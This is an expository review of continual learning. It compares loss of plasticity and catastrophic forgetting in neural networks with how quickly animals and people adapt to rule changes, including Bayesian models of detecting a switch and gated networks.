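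A network can learn new information quickly if it fits what the network already knows. The same simulated network, after learning only that a sparrow is a bird, also gave sensible answers about what sparrows have and can do. McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems Theory*, revised the theory to account for such cases. French likewise reports that training a network beforehand on a random sample from a domain with a lot of regular structure can eliminate catastrophic interference. This matches the finding that earlier training reduces the number of examples a new task requires.

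### Loss of plasticity

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, say that a network has lost plasticity if training can no longer improve it as effectively as a network with fresh random weights. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting but also stops it from learning, whereas resetting all of them restores its plasticity but erases everything it knew. Lost plasticity slows adaptation to any task, so it matters even if old tasks never return.

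The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in August 2024. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues built a long series of equally hard tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. They trained it on 1,200 images for 250 passes, tested it on 200 others, and moved on to the next pair.

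On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network at every learning rate shown. An earlier version of the paper, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. The researchers reset the output weights at every task switch, and a linear network has no other weights, so it started each task from scratch. After thousands of tasks, the deep network therefore did about as well as a linear network trained only on the current task.

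Dohare and colleagues ran other experiments that bear on the causes. In one, a learner controlled a simulated ant while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, and it did worse after each change. Its performance also collapsed when the friction stayed constant. Reinforcement learning produces its own distribution shift, since a learner that behaves differently gathers different data. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that learners cycling through a series of Atari games lost the ability to learn good strategies. Dohare and colleagues also trained networks to classify handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each task. They varied the width from 100 to 10,000 units per layer, and the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, which is the opposite of what the argument from many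 parameters would suggest.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training with occasional resets of individual units. The algorithm scores each unit by how strongly it affects the next layer, based on the size of its output and its outgoing weights. It periodically picks the least useful unit, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the network's outputs barely change. New units are exempt for a while, since they would otherwise have the lowest scores and be reset again immediately. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced one of a layer's 512 units about every 200 updates. With continual backpropagation, the network kept its plasticity throughout the ImageNet test.

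In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, a plain penalty on large weights, with no randomness, let the ImageNet network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks, but it only partly prevented the loss of plasticity on scrambled digits. These results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that only methods that keep injecting random variety can maintain plasticity indefinitely.

### Proposed causes

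The simplest cause of lost plasticity is that units go dormant. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their summed input is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is also zero, and training can no longer revive it. In the scrambled-digit test, up to a quarter of the units died over 800 tasks. Lyle and colleagues saw the number of dead units rise sharply right after a task change, which suggests that the switch itself causes damage. They also found "zombie" units, which had become effectively linear. These still pass gradients on, but a network with too many of them can represent only simpler functions. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that purely linear networks, including deep ones, do not lose plasticity, so a linear model may adapt slowly after every reversal but does not get slower over time.

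Weights also tend to grow during long training. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) associates larger weights with sharper curvature of the loss, which lowers the learning rate that training can tolerate. In networks with normalization layers, which rescale activity to a standard size, larger weights also reduce the effect of each update. Multiplying the weights by ten leaves the outputs the same but makes the gradient ten times smaller. A step of plain gradient descent is then ten times shorter while the weight vector is ten times longer, so the step changes the vector's direction by about a hundredth as much.

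The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, can also carry stale information across a shift. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a much longer running average of their squares. Near the end of a task, both the gradients and the divisor are small. If the gradient then jumps to a large, steady value, the divisor lags behind, and with Adam's default settings the steps grow to about six and a half times their normal size within a dozen updates. A slow transition would give the divisor time to catch up.

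*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) proposed that networks lose plasticity because training gradually flattens the loss in many directions, leaving gradient descent fewer directions to work with on the next task. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that networks lose most of their meaningful directions of curvature at the start of a new task, before they fail to learn it.

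Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, trace a similar problem to the weight matrices. Each matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and long training makes this imbalance grow roughly exponentially. Gradients pass back through the same matrices, so if a new task's gradients lie along the weak directions, little signal reaches the earlier layers. To isolate the effect, the researchers started networks with a chosen number of strong directions and made all the others 100,000 times weaker. Networks with fewer strong directions took more steps to fit a set of digits. The researchers also proved that learning time in a simplified two-layer linear network can grow at least with the logarithm of the imbalance, a weak bound because squaring the imbalance only doubles it.

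Lyle and colleagues found several independent causes of plasticity loss, so fixing one leaves the others in place. They kept it negligible on several artificial benchmarks by combining layer normalization with a penalty on large weights. Dohare and colleagues found that normalization made plasticity loss worse, but they tested a different kind, which relies on running statistics of the data.

### Does abruptness itself do the damage?

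Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly. To vary the abruptness, Lyle and colleagues trained a network to memorize random labels for a set of small photographs, then replaced a different share of the labels at a time in each condition, keeping the total number of replacements the same. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm. At 10%, performance declined rapidly, and the largest changes did the most damage.

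Liu and Mou (2026) focused on this question in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* and tested it on four benchmarks, two with images and two with text. The first two in the table measure whether a network can still fit its training data, and the other two whether it can still learn patterns that carry over to new data.

| Benchmark | What changes with each task | Result with abrupt switches and no remedy |
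| --- | --- | --- |
| Random Image Labeling | Every image gets a new random label | On digits, accuracy falls from 100% to guessing after 50 tasks |
| Random Seq2Seq | The network must match new random strings to each other | The score on the training data declines |
| Random Pixel Permuting | The pixels of all images get a new scrambling | Test accuracy falls by about 10% over 100 tasks |
| Bigram Cipher | A new secret code turns pairs of neighboring letters into output letters | The test score falls to 20% after 50 tasks |

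The networks ranged from one with four layers of 256 units, used for the digits, to an image network with about 11 million weights. For the text tasks, Liu and Mou used the first block of a small pre-trained language model.

They made the transitions gradual in three ways. For random labels, they faded the old label into an even spread over all labels, then faded that spread into the new label. For scrambled pixels, they averaged each image's old and new versions, gradually increasing the weight on the new one. The third method, task sampling, works for any pair of tasks. It mixes old and new examples in each intermediate training set and raises the share of new ones step by step. All their main experiments used 50 steps per transition.

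Gradual transitions preserved most of the plasticity. Blended labels beat every standard remedy on the digits, though the network lost some plasticity after about 35 tasks. Task sampling did best on the random strings but only matched the best remedies on the cipher. With abrupt switches, accuracy dropped after 20 tasks on the digits and after 12 on the cipher. A single halfway stage delayed the decline, and 50 transition steps kept performance nearly perfect throughout. Finer transitions also left fewer dormant units and a less steeply curved loss.

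Liu and Mou explain the result by picturing the loss as a landscape over the weights, with a basin around each good setting. An abrupt switch changes the whole landscape at once and may leave the old weights in a basin with a poor minimum. A small change only shifts the basin, so the weights stay inside it and gradient descent takes them to the new minimum before the next change. For example, if the basin has a radius of 1 and training has brought the weights to within 0.5 of the minimum, they remain inside the basin if the minimum moves by less than 0.5. The proof adds a small correction because the guaranteed radius shrinks slightly with every change.

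The proof makes three assumptions. The slope of the loss must not change too quickly, the loss must be bowl-shaped near each minimum, and each small change of task must amount to multiplying the weights by a matrix W close to the identity, so that the new loss at θ equals the old loss at Wθ. Liu and Mou list the first two as limitations. The third deserves as much caution, because it assumes that the new task has a solution as good as the old one and close to it. This assumption does not hold for the one-weight network. As examples of −2x gradually replace examples of 2x, the best weight moves from 2 through 0 to −2, and multiplying a nonzero weight by a W close to the identity cannot give 0. Gradient descent would still follow the moving minimum easily, so it can track gradual change in some cases the theorem does not cover.

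Dohare and colleagues provide a partial counterexample, showing that slow change does not always protect a network from losing plasticity. In one of their tests, a single input bit flipped periodically while the correct rule stayed the same, and networks with six kinds of unit all lost plasticity. This situation is special because each network had only five hidden units and could not represent the rule, so it had to keep tracking an approximation. They also found that plasticity falls when tasks change only every million examples, but this does not contradict Liu and Mou, because those changes were rare but still abrupt.

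Liu and Mou conclude that benchmarks should control for abruptness, and that current ones may exaggerate how serious plasticity loss is under realistic conditions. Their example of realistic change is the word "sick", which acquired the sense "cool" while the old meaning stayed in use. Gradual change is a fair assumption for language, but a hospital in the spring of 2020 had no such transition. Benchmarks built on abrupt switches also combine two problems that are better measured separately, namely how many examples a network needs to adapt after one switch and how much damage builds up over many. In these experiments, the damage took a dozen or more switches to show. A deployed model that meets one abrupt shift mostly faces the first problem, and the benchmarks provide little information about it because they usually report accuracy over a whole task.

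When a shift is abrupt, Liu and Mou suggest simulating a gradual one by interpolation or sampling. This requires keeping the old data, and it deliberately delays adaptation, since the network keeps training after the shift on old answers that are now wrong. With blended labels, the network is at one stage even trained to predict every label as equally likely. This approach may suit a system that will face hundreds of shifts and can train offline before it is needed again, but it is a poor choice for one that must give correct answers within a few examples.

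### What the standard remedies speed up

Durstewitz and colleagues group the remedies into four families: replaying old examples, penalizing changes to the weights, giving tasks separate parts of the network, and resetting some units.

Replay is the engineering version of interleaved learning. It works even without the old data. Anthony Robins showed in 1995 that a network can be fed random inputs before it learns something new, and that mixing the resulting input-output pairs into later training preserves much of the old function. But replay slows the learning of new material, as the penguin simulation showed, and after a reversal it can prevent it. If half the examples follow 2x and half follow −2x, the best weight for the one-weight network is 0, which is wrong under both rules. A penalty that ties the weight to its old value has the same effect. If the penalty is as strong as the loss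 on the new examples, the weight again settles at 0, and even a penalty one tenth as strong stops it at about −1.6. Both methods suit a new task that adds to the old ones, and both are harmful when it replaces them. (Penalties on the size of the weights, which help to maintain plasticity, pull toward zero instead of toward the old solution.)

Separate modules protect old tasks completely as long as later training doesn't change the weights of the modules that handle them. They can also speed up adaptation when an old task returns, since the network only has to select the right module instead of relearning the task. To select it, the network needs a signal, which can come from outside or be inferred from recent errors, and a small set of gates can carry that signal. If no existing module fits a task, the network still has to train one.

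Resets can at best make a network that has lost plasticity learn as fast as a fresh one, and in the ImageNet tests a fresh network went through 3,000 weight updates per task. Resetting whole networks also throws away useful knowledge. When Dohare and colleagues added photograph classes five at a time, a network that kept its weights did better than one retrained from scratch until it had about 40 classes, but ended up 5% worse at 100. Continual backpropagation removed this later deficit. Kastner and colleagues likewise argue that common resets discard more than they need to. Their alternative leaves the directions of each weight matrix alone and only limits how strongly or weakly the matrix can stretch its input.

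Durstewitz and colleagues object that most of these methods aim to preserve old knowledge rather than take in new knowledge quickly. In the theory of complementary learning systems, a separate, fast store takes in new knowledge. French describes two early models of this kind, in which one network handles new input and another holds long-term knowledge. The two networks exchange random input-output pairs of the kind Robins used. Both models forget gradually, as people do, but the networks that handle new input still learn by changing their weights.

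## How animals adjust within a few trials

Experiments on animals usually measure adaptation speed in trials. On each trial the animal faces one situation, responds once and experiences the outcome, so a trial corresponds to one example. The animal typically gets less information than a network in training. Durstewitz and colleagues note that most tasks give it a reward or no reward and rarely reveal the correct response.

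### Harlow's monkeys

The psychologist Harry Harlow published the classic experiment in 1949. A monkey chose between two objects, one of which earned a reward, and had a limited number of trials to learn which. Harlow repeated this with 344 different pairs. The monkey had to guess on the first trial with each pair, so its second choice showed what it had learned from one example. The monkeys' second choices were right 52% of the time on the first eight pairs, improved gradually, and were right more than 90% of the time on the last 112 (Medin, 1972, *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*).

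Remembering which objects had been rewarded before could not help, because the objects were new. A monkey could still solve every pair after one trial by repeating its first choice if that earned a reward and otherwise switching to the other object. The monkeys needed a lot of practice before they did this. At six trials per pair, a common number in such experiments, 344 pairs come to about 2,000 trials.

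Harlow concluded that the monkey had acquired "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem" and doubted that it remembered much about individual pairs. Later work showed that monkeys remember them well. In one study that Medin reviews, four monkeys trained on 72 pairs still chose correctly about 90% of the time after gaps of 30 to 210 days. Medin questioned whether the monkeys had learned an abstract strategy and proposed that they generalized from one problem to the next based on the reward they expected.

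The kind of practice mattered. Monkeys that spent 2,000 trials on only six pairs later did no better on new pairs than monkeys without that training. But monkeys that practiced every combination of four objects did very well on new pairs immediately, as did chimpanzees that had practiced a single pair whose correct object kept reversing. In both successful cases, an object that had been correct was often wrong later, which may have taught the animals to rely on the latest outcome.

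### Switching between rules

Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys*, tested both species on a version of a card-sorting test. On each trial, subjects chose among four objects, each with one of four colors, one of four shapes and one of four patterns. The hidden rule was one of these twelve features, such as red, and the correct choice was the object with that feature. The rule changed without warning once a subject had mastered it.

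People needed about 6 trials to learn a new rule, and well-trained monkeys about 28, or 21 after a correction for differences in how the two tests defined success. A learner that kept track of all twelve possible rules, and always had an informative enough object to choose, could find the right one in about four trials on average. A simulated player that tested one feature at a time, keeping it after a success and dropping it after a failure, took about 13. People therefore came close to the four-trial limit by drawing conclusions about several features from each outcome. The monkeys also learned about several features at once, but they stuck to the old rule for longer, made more choices that seemed random, and learned less from failures.

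Other animals switch quickly between two rules they know well. In *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance*, monkeys had to look either toward a spot of light or away from it, and they typically detected an unannounced rule change within about four trials. Mice in *Rule-based modulation of a sensorimotor transformation across cortical areas* switched between responding to touch and responding to light several times per session, but they often needed help, which the experimenters gave as a drop of water at the correct spout on the ninth trial.

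An animal can adapt quickly to one part of a rule and slowly to another. In *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task*, Bouchacourt, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) trained two monkeys on three rules. Each rule required the monkey to judge either the color or the shape of an image and look toward one of two opposite corners of the screen. Rules 1 and 3 used the same pair of corners, while Rule 2 used the other pair. The screen flashed when the rule changed, but the flash did not indicate the new rule.

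When Rule 1 began to apply, one of the monkeys found the right pair of corners within five trials 97% of the time. But it got the first trial wrong every time, and even after 50 trials it chose the right corner of the pair only 77% of the time. On Rule 2 it was right on 81% of first trials. A model that learned gradually from errors found the right pair within five trials in only 58% of Rule 1 blocks. A model that was given all three rules and only had to infer which one applied found the pair as fast as the monkey, but did not explain why the monkey was slow to learn which corner of the pair to choose. A hybrid that inferred the pair and kept relearning which image went with which corner fitted the behavior well. This relearning may also explain why Rule 2 was easier, since no other rule used its corners, whereas Rules 1 and 3 could overwrite each other, much as two tasks do in a network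 with shared weights.

### Sudden improvements

Average learning curves usually rise smoothly, but individual animals often improve suddenly. Suppose ten rats each jump from 50% to 100% correct, the first at trial 10, the next at trial 20, and so on. The average then rises by five percentage points every ten trials, although no rat improves gradually. Durstewitz and colleagues describe such jumps even when the rule is new to the animal. The jumps are accompanied by rapid changes in the activity of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

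The recordings come from experiments like the one in *Abrupt transitions between prefrontal neural ensemble states accompany behavioral transitions* (Durstewitz, Vittoz and colleagues, 2010). The researchers followed groups of prefrontal neurons trial by trial while rats worked out a new rule. The neurons had distinct, lasting patterns of activity under the familiar and new rules, and the change between them was often abrupt and happened close to when the rats' performance jumped. The researchers interpret this abrupt change as a decision based on accumulated evidence, perhaps with moments of insight.

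Gradual learning can also produce a jump in performance. The weight in the one-weight network takes 17 examples to move from 2 to near −2, but if we record only whether the output has the right sign, it changes from wrong to right at the fourth update. Durstewitz and colleagues point out that networks trained by gradient descent can also change their behavior suddenly when a small change in the weights reorganizes how activity evolves. The jump in neural activity is better evidence for a switch, but synapses may also have changed in the few trials before it.

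Animals can also learn faster than their performance suggests. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) describes mice that had to lick after one tone to get water and hold back after another. The researchers occasionally ran trials without water. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on these trials than on ordinary ones, where thirst and exploration may have led them to lick at the wrong tone. Moore and Kuchibhotla argue that animals can learn a task within a few dozen trials but take much longer to perform it consistently.

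### Extinction

In extinction, a response that used to bring a reward no longer does, and the animal gradually stops making it. *Differential Effects of Dorsal and Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex Inactivation* uses a standard procedure. Rats learned to poke their noses into a hole for sugar, and then the sugar stopped. Once each rat had made fewer than 20 pokes per session for two sessions in a row, the researchers tested whether a cue that had accompanied the sugar would bring the response back. *Are AMPA Receptor Positive Allosteric Modulators Potential Pharmacotherapeutics for Addiction?* describes the same procedure, with drugs in place of sugar, as a model of relapse. It also describes the idea that extinction is forgetting as a common misconception.

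According to Durstewitz and colleagues, the animal suppresses the old behavior instead of unlearning it, and quickly resumes it when the reward returns. If the one-weight network learned that its answer should now always be 0, its weight would move from 2 to 0 and the old rule would be lost. To suppress a rule and keep it available, a system has to store the rule separately from whatever suppresses it. Animals do not always benefit from earlier learning in this way. For example, the rats took just as long to readjust to a 40-second wait for food.

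### People switching between tasks

Adaptation can also be fast because a cue shows which task applies. Steyvers, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *A large-scale analysis of task switching practice effects across the lifespan*, studied an online game in which leaves point in one direction and drift in the same or another direction. The leaves' color and a label show the player whether to report where the leaves point or where they drift. The main sample covered the first 60 games of each of 1,000 people, and another covered 15 enthusiasts who each played between 3,000 and 13,733 games.

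Players were slowest and least accurate on the first trial after a switch, then improved over the next few trials. Practice made them faster and more accurate, but even extended practice did not remove the delay after a switch. To explain this, Steyvers and colleagues gave each of the two tasks an activation, a number that sets how strongly its information counts toward the answer. After a switch, each trial moves the activations toward new target values:

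activation(new) = activation(old) + rate × (target − activation(old))

Like gradient descent on a single weight, this process closes a fixed fraction of the gap on each step, but it adjusts only two numbers and does not change the player's knowledge of the tasks. Practice raised the rates and the target for the relevant task. But even after 10,000 games, it had not lowered the activation that the irrelevant task kept, so the wrong direction still interfered.

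Players aged 71 to 80 with 1,000 games behind them switched about as fast as people in their twenties with 15 games. These players chose to keep playing, and the result may not extend beyond this game. Because the cue was visible on every trial, the game measures how long players take to act on a known task (in milliseconds) rather than how many examples they need to identify one. Sandbrink and colleagues compared their gated network with human task switching.

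Training order affects people and standard deep networks differently. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues had people sort pictures of trees under two rules that depended on different features. Some people practiced one rule at a time in long blocks, and others practiced both in mixed order. Those who had trained in blocks did better on a later test that mixed the rules. Standard deep networks trained on the same tasks did worse after training in blocks, because they forgot the first rule.

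The researchers inferred from people's errors that blocked practice had helped them keep the two rules separate. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* found a similar advantage with stories. Participants read 200 short stories one sentence at a time and predicted what would happen next. Each story followed one of two patterns depending on its starting location, but participants had to discover this themselves. People did better when the stories were grouped by pattern, unlike a simulated learner with one shared memory store, which suggests that people split the experience into separate situations.

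In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, as in the word-pair test, a task signal alone did not keep a plain network from forgetting. To match people, the researchers added a rule that strengthened the links between each task signal and the units useful for that task. They also let the signal linger after a switch, which made mixed practice harder.

### A higher learning rate or a different state

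This research often explains fast change in two ways. In one, a surprising error makes the learner update its current estimate by more than usual. In the other, the learner concludes that the situation has changed and switches to a different estimate it had already stored.

Suppose a person has long reached with no sideways deflection, and one day their reaches are deflected by 30 degrees. A learner that keeps a single estimate of the deflection moves it a fraction of the way toward each new observation. If that fraction, the learning rate, is 0.2, the first deflected reach moves the estimate from 0 to 6 degrees. If the surprise raises the learning rate to 0.8, the estimate moves to 24 degrees.

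Suppose the learner knows two situations, with deflections of 0 and 30 degrees, and expects a change on 5% of trials. Single observations are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the learner was in the first situation and now observes 30 degrees, that observation is 90 times as likely in the second situation as in the first, so the probability of the second rises from 5% to 83%. Averaging the two stored estimates, weighted by their probabilities, gives 25 degrees.

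After one trial, the two learners are thus almost indistinguishable. If the deflection goes back to 0, the learner with a single estimate has to learn the old value again because it has overwritten it, while the other learner still has it stored. If the deflection is an unfamiliar 15 degrees, the learner with a single estimate does better, because its high learning rate moves it to 12 degrees. The other learner barely moves, because 15 is equally likely in both situations it knows. To do better, it has to recognize that the situation is new and start a new estimate. That estimate should rely almost entirely on the latest observation, which amounts to a learning rate near 1.

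A high learning rate is safe here because there is only one number to update. In the sign-flip model with 1,000 weights, any rate above about 0.002 makes the error grow. A brain could therefore raise its learning rate sharply after a surprise only if what has to change is stored in a few quantities, or in well-separated ones.

### Human reaching as a test case

Researchers can test these accounts trial by trial using reaching movements. In a typical experiment, a person moves a robotic handle toward a target while the robot pushes the hand sideways. At first the hand veers off course, but over many trials the person learns to push back. Researchers can then reverse the push, remove it, or guide the hand so that it always arrives on target and the person sees no error.

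Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, proposed that two processes learn from the same errors. The fast one responds strongly to each error but forgets quickly, and the slow one responds weakly but retains what it learns. The person's correction is their sum. If e is the error on the current trial,

fast(new) = 0.6 × fast(old) + 0.2 × e

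slow(new) = 0.99 × slow(old) + 0.02 × e

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the robot pushes with a strength of 1. After long practice, the correction settles at 0.71, of which the slow process supplies 0.57. Then the push reverses. After three trials the total correction is only 0.01, although the slow process is still at 0.47, because the fast process has reached −0.46 and cancels it. If the robot now guides the hand so that there are no errors, the fast process fades within a few trials and the slow one barely changes. After five trials, the correction has climbed back to 0.41, more than half its level before the reversal, without any new training.

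Smith and colleagues found spontaneous recovery in people, as the model predicted. The model explains how old behavior can return after seeming to vanish, as it does after extinction. Neither process has to detect that the situation changed, and both can be ordinary error-driven learning. The fast process adapts quickly because it has a large learning rate, but it also forgets quickly.

*Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference* lists other effects the model predicts, including savings (faster learning the second time), interference from earlier learning that slows new learning, and retention over 24 hours. But the data in that study converged more slowly than the model allowed, which suggests that there are even slower processes. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* also argues for slower processes, citing skills such as using chopsticks,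 which take months or years to master and then last.

The COIN (contextual inference) model, which Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert published in 2021, explains the same effects as the result of inferring the current context. It keeps a separate memory for each context, such as "push to the left" or "no push", and a probability that each context applies. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (2026) summarizes how it works. On each trial, the model averages the corrections from all the memories, weighted by the probabilities. After the movement, it uses the error to revise the probabilities and then to update each memory in proportion to the probability of its context. It can also add a context when none of the existing ones fits. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* gives the example of lifting an object, whose size and texture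 suggest, before the hand feels any weight, whether a memory for heavy or light objects applies.

In this account, spontaneous recovery can happen without any memory changing. When the robot hides all errors, the feedback no longer indicates which context applies, and the learner's belief drifts back toward the context that was common before. Heald and colleagues call a change in the memories "proper learning" and a change in how much each memory is used "apparent learning". This distinction resembles the one between a weight update and a change of context, and the two are easy to confuse from behavior alone.

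Heald and colleagues predicted that two trials with the original push would bring the old correction back strongly, and they confirmed this in an experiment. In the two-timescale model, two such trials act mainly on the fast process, so most of their effect should fade within a few trials. In the experiment the effect lasted, as expected if people had concluded from the two trials that the old situation was back.

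Contextual inference is one of several proposed explanations. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* explains some effects of context through simple links between cues and corrections, as in Pavlov's experiments with dogs, but acknowledges that these links do not explain spontaneous recovery or savings. It also notes that people learn faster when the disturbance is consistent from trial to trial, which a variable learning rate can explain. Like contextual inference, the disturbance observer model lets several processes learn in parallel, some without any immediate effect on behavior, but it does not assign a probability to each context. *Structuring the World* (2026) defends contextual inference on the ground that people rarely have direct information about whether the context has changed or whether the new one is familiar.

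### Comparing animals with machines

The contrast between slow networks and fast animals reflects several differences. One is that brains can also change their synapses, the biological counterpart of weights, very quickly. In behavioral timescale plasticity, first studied in the hippocampus, a long-lasting electrical event in a neuron strengthens synapses that were active within a few seconds of it, while others may weaken. One or a few such events leave a lasting memory. Durstewitz and colleagues describe a simulation by Wu and Maass in which a network with this mechanism stored patterns immediately and later recovered them from partial or noisy versions.

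An animal that adapts within a few trials may still have changed its synapses, since lasting changes to connections may not have to be slow. A large change does little harm to existing memories if different memories use mostly different synapses. Researchers do not know how much of an animal's adjustment to a new rule comes from synaptic changes and how much from changes in neural activity. An influential theory holds that the prefrontal cortex can learn through its activity alone, as some recurrent networks do.

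Another difference is the training before the test. Moore and Kuchibhotla report that laboratory animals often take hundreds to thousands of trials to reach expert performance. Experimenters usually teach parts of the main task separately first, such as pressing a lever and then pressing it only when a light is on. Harlow's monkeys improved over hundreds of problems, and Goudar and colleagues tested monkeys that already knew the card-sorting game. Much of these animals' speed comes from what they have already learned, so comparing them with an untrained network makes their way of learning look faster than it is.

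Animals also get part of their head start from development. Durstewitz and colleagues note that the brain's sensory and motor areas mature early and then change little, so an animal learning a new rule can build on stable representations of objects and movements, much as fine-tuning can build on frozen layers.

Animals are born with prior knowledge from evolution. Some writers therefore compare training by gradient descent with evolution, and in-context learning with what an animal learns in its lifetime. On this view, a monkey in Harlow's experiment corresponds to a trained network that receives examples in its context, and the billions of training examples correspond to the experience of the monkey's ancestors.

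The analogy between evolution and gradient descent has a serious weakness, because evolution passes on far less information. Gradient descent passes on every weight, and a 7-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 14 gigabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 0.75 gigabytes, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses. Evolution therefore can't set synapses one by one, and can only pass on rules for building a brain and learning with it. An animal has to learn from its own experience much of what a trained network stores in its weights, such as facts and vocabulary. That experience changes synapses, so an animal's lifetime also includes the kind of learning that the analogy assigns to evolution.

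A fair comparison would give the animal and the network similar experience with related tasks, and a rule that is either familiar to both or new to both. Harlow's monkeys after 300 pairs of objects would be compared with a network trained on 300 pairs, and monkeys new to the problem with a network that could recognize objects but had no training on it. The network could adapt through its weights, its context or both.

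The feedback would also have to match. In the card-sorting task, a wrong choice eliminates only 3 of the 12 possible rules, whereas seeing the correct object eliminates 9. A learner that saw the correct object on every trial could find the rule in under three trials on average, even with randomly composed objects, so a network trained on correct answers has an advantage over an animal that only gets rewards. Either both learners or neither should get a signal that the rule has changed, and both should meet the same standard of success.

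Finally, the experimenters would need to test both learners again later, without repeating the examples. In one study that Medin reviews, young monkeys given six trials on each of 90 pairs still chose correctly more often than chance a month later. A network that adapted only through its context would return to guessing once that context was gone.

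## Adapting by changing a small task variable

When a familiar task returns and a network's weights still encode it, the network only has to identify which task is current. It can record this in a few numbers, called the task variable. How quickly it can set them depends on how much evidence each example provides and on the network's estimate of how often the task changes.

### Evidence for a switch

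Suppose each number in a stream comes from one of two Gaussian sources, with means of 0.2 and 0.8 and the same standard deviation of 0.1. At each step, the active source changes with probability 0.005. Hummos, del Río and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a stream like this in *Gradient-based inference of abstract task representations for generalization in neural networks*. An ideal learner that knows both means, the standard deviation and the switch probability can track the active source by using Bayes' theorem to update one number, the probability that the first source is active.

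That number, L, is the logarithm of the odds that the source with mean 0.8 is active. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, write its update as

L(new) = ψ(L(old)) + evidence

The evidence is the logarithm of how many times more probable the latest observation is under the source with mean 0.8 than under the other. For an observation x and a standard deviation σ, it equals 0.6(x − 0.5)/σ². Its unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The function ψ allows for the chance that the source has changed since the last observation. If H is the switch probability, then

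ψ(L) = L + log((1 − H)/H + e^(−L)) − log((1 − H)/H + e^L)

When L is near zero, ψ leaves it almost unchanged. For large L, ψ levels off at log((1 − H)/H), which is 5.3 nats when H is 0.005. So even after thousands of steps with the same source, the learner never carries forward more than 5.3 nats of belief in it.

An observation from the source with mean 0.8 carries 18 nats on average. After a switch to this source, a single observation therefore typically takes L from −5.3 to about 12.7. The evidence varies from one observation to the next, with a standard deviation of 6 nats, but about 98% of observations carry more than the 5.3 nats needed. (An appendix of the paper by Hummos and colleagues gives a switch probability of 0.05 instead, which lowers the ceiling to 2.9 nats and makes detection easier still.)

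Noisier data slow the learner down. With a standard deviation of 0.6, an observation carries only 0.5 nats on average. If every observation carried exactly that amount, L would change sign on the eighth observation after a switch.

A learner that assumes no switch can occur does much worse. With H = 0, ψ(L) = L, so evidence accumulates without limit. After 30 observations from the old source, the learner needs about 30 from the new one to cancel them. Cleaner data do not help: with the smaller noise, the old observations add up to 540 nats and each new one removes 18, so it still needs 30. How fast this learner adapts depends only on how long the old conditions lasted. Old evidence can mislead language models in a similar way.

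Expecting frequent changes can also reduce accuracy. At H = 0.5 the learner uses only the latest observation, which, with the larger noise, points to the right source only 69% of the time. Glaze and colleagues tested whether people adjust to the switch rate. Participants judged which of two triangles on a screen had produced a star, while the switch probability varied between blocks from 0.05 to 0.95. For 43 of 48 people, a model whose expected switch rate could differ between blocks fitted the choices better than one with a single rate. Participants' expected rates had a correlation of 0.72 with the true rates.

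Holding more tasks adds little to the evidence needed to identify the current one. If a switch can lead to any of 999 other tasks with equal probability, each starts log 999 ≈ 6.9 nats further behind than it would as the only alternative. When each observation favors the true task over every other by 0.5 nats, the learner needs about 22 observations instead of eight. When each favors it by 18 nats, the learner still usually needs only one.

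### Gates that learn faster than weights

The ideal learner starts out knowing both sources. Sandbrink and colleagues studied how a network could develop the stored tasks and the variable that selects them at the same time, from a stream that never indicates which task applies or when it changes. With two paths, their model computes

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

Each W is a complete weight matrix, and each c is a gate, a single number that scales its matrix's output. A matrix and its gate form a path. In the main simulation, the input has 20 entries and the output has 10, so each matrix has 200 weights and the two gates control 400 weights in total. Each of the two tasks is defined by a fixed random matrix that maps inputs to correct outputs, and the two tasks' correct outputs for the same input are unrelated. The tasks alternate in blocks.

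Gradient descent trains the weights and gates together, but the gates' learning rate is about 43 times as high. Their timescale, the inverse of the learning rate, is 0.03, compared with 1.3 for the weights. One penalty discourages negative gate values, and another keeps the sum of the gates' sizes close to 1. Neither forces the network to divide the tasks between its paths, because the error and both penalties would be zero if both weight matrices contained the current task and both gates were 0.5.

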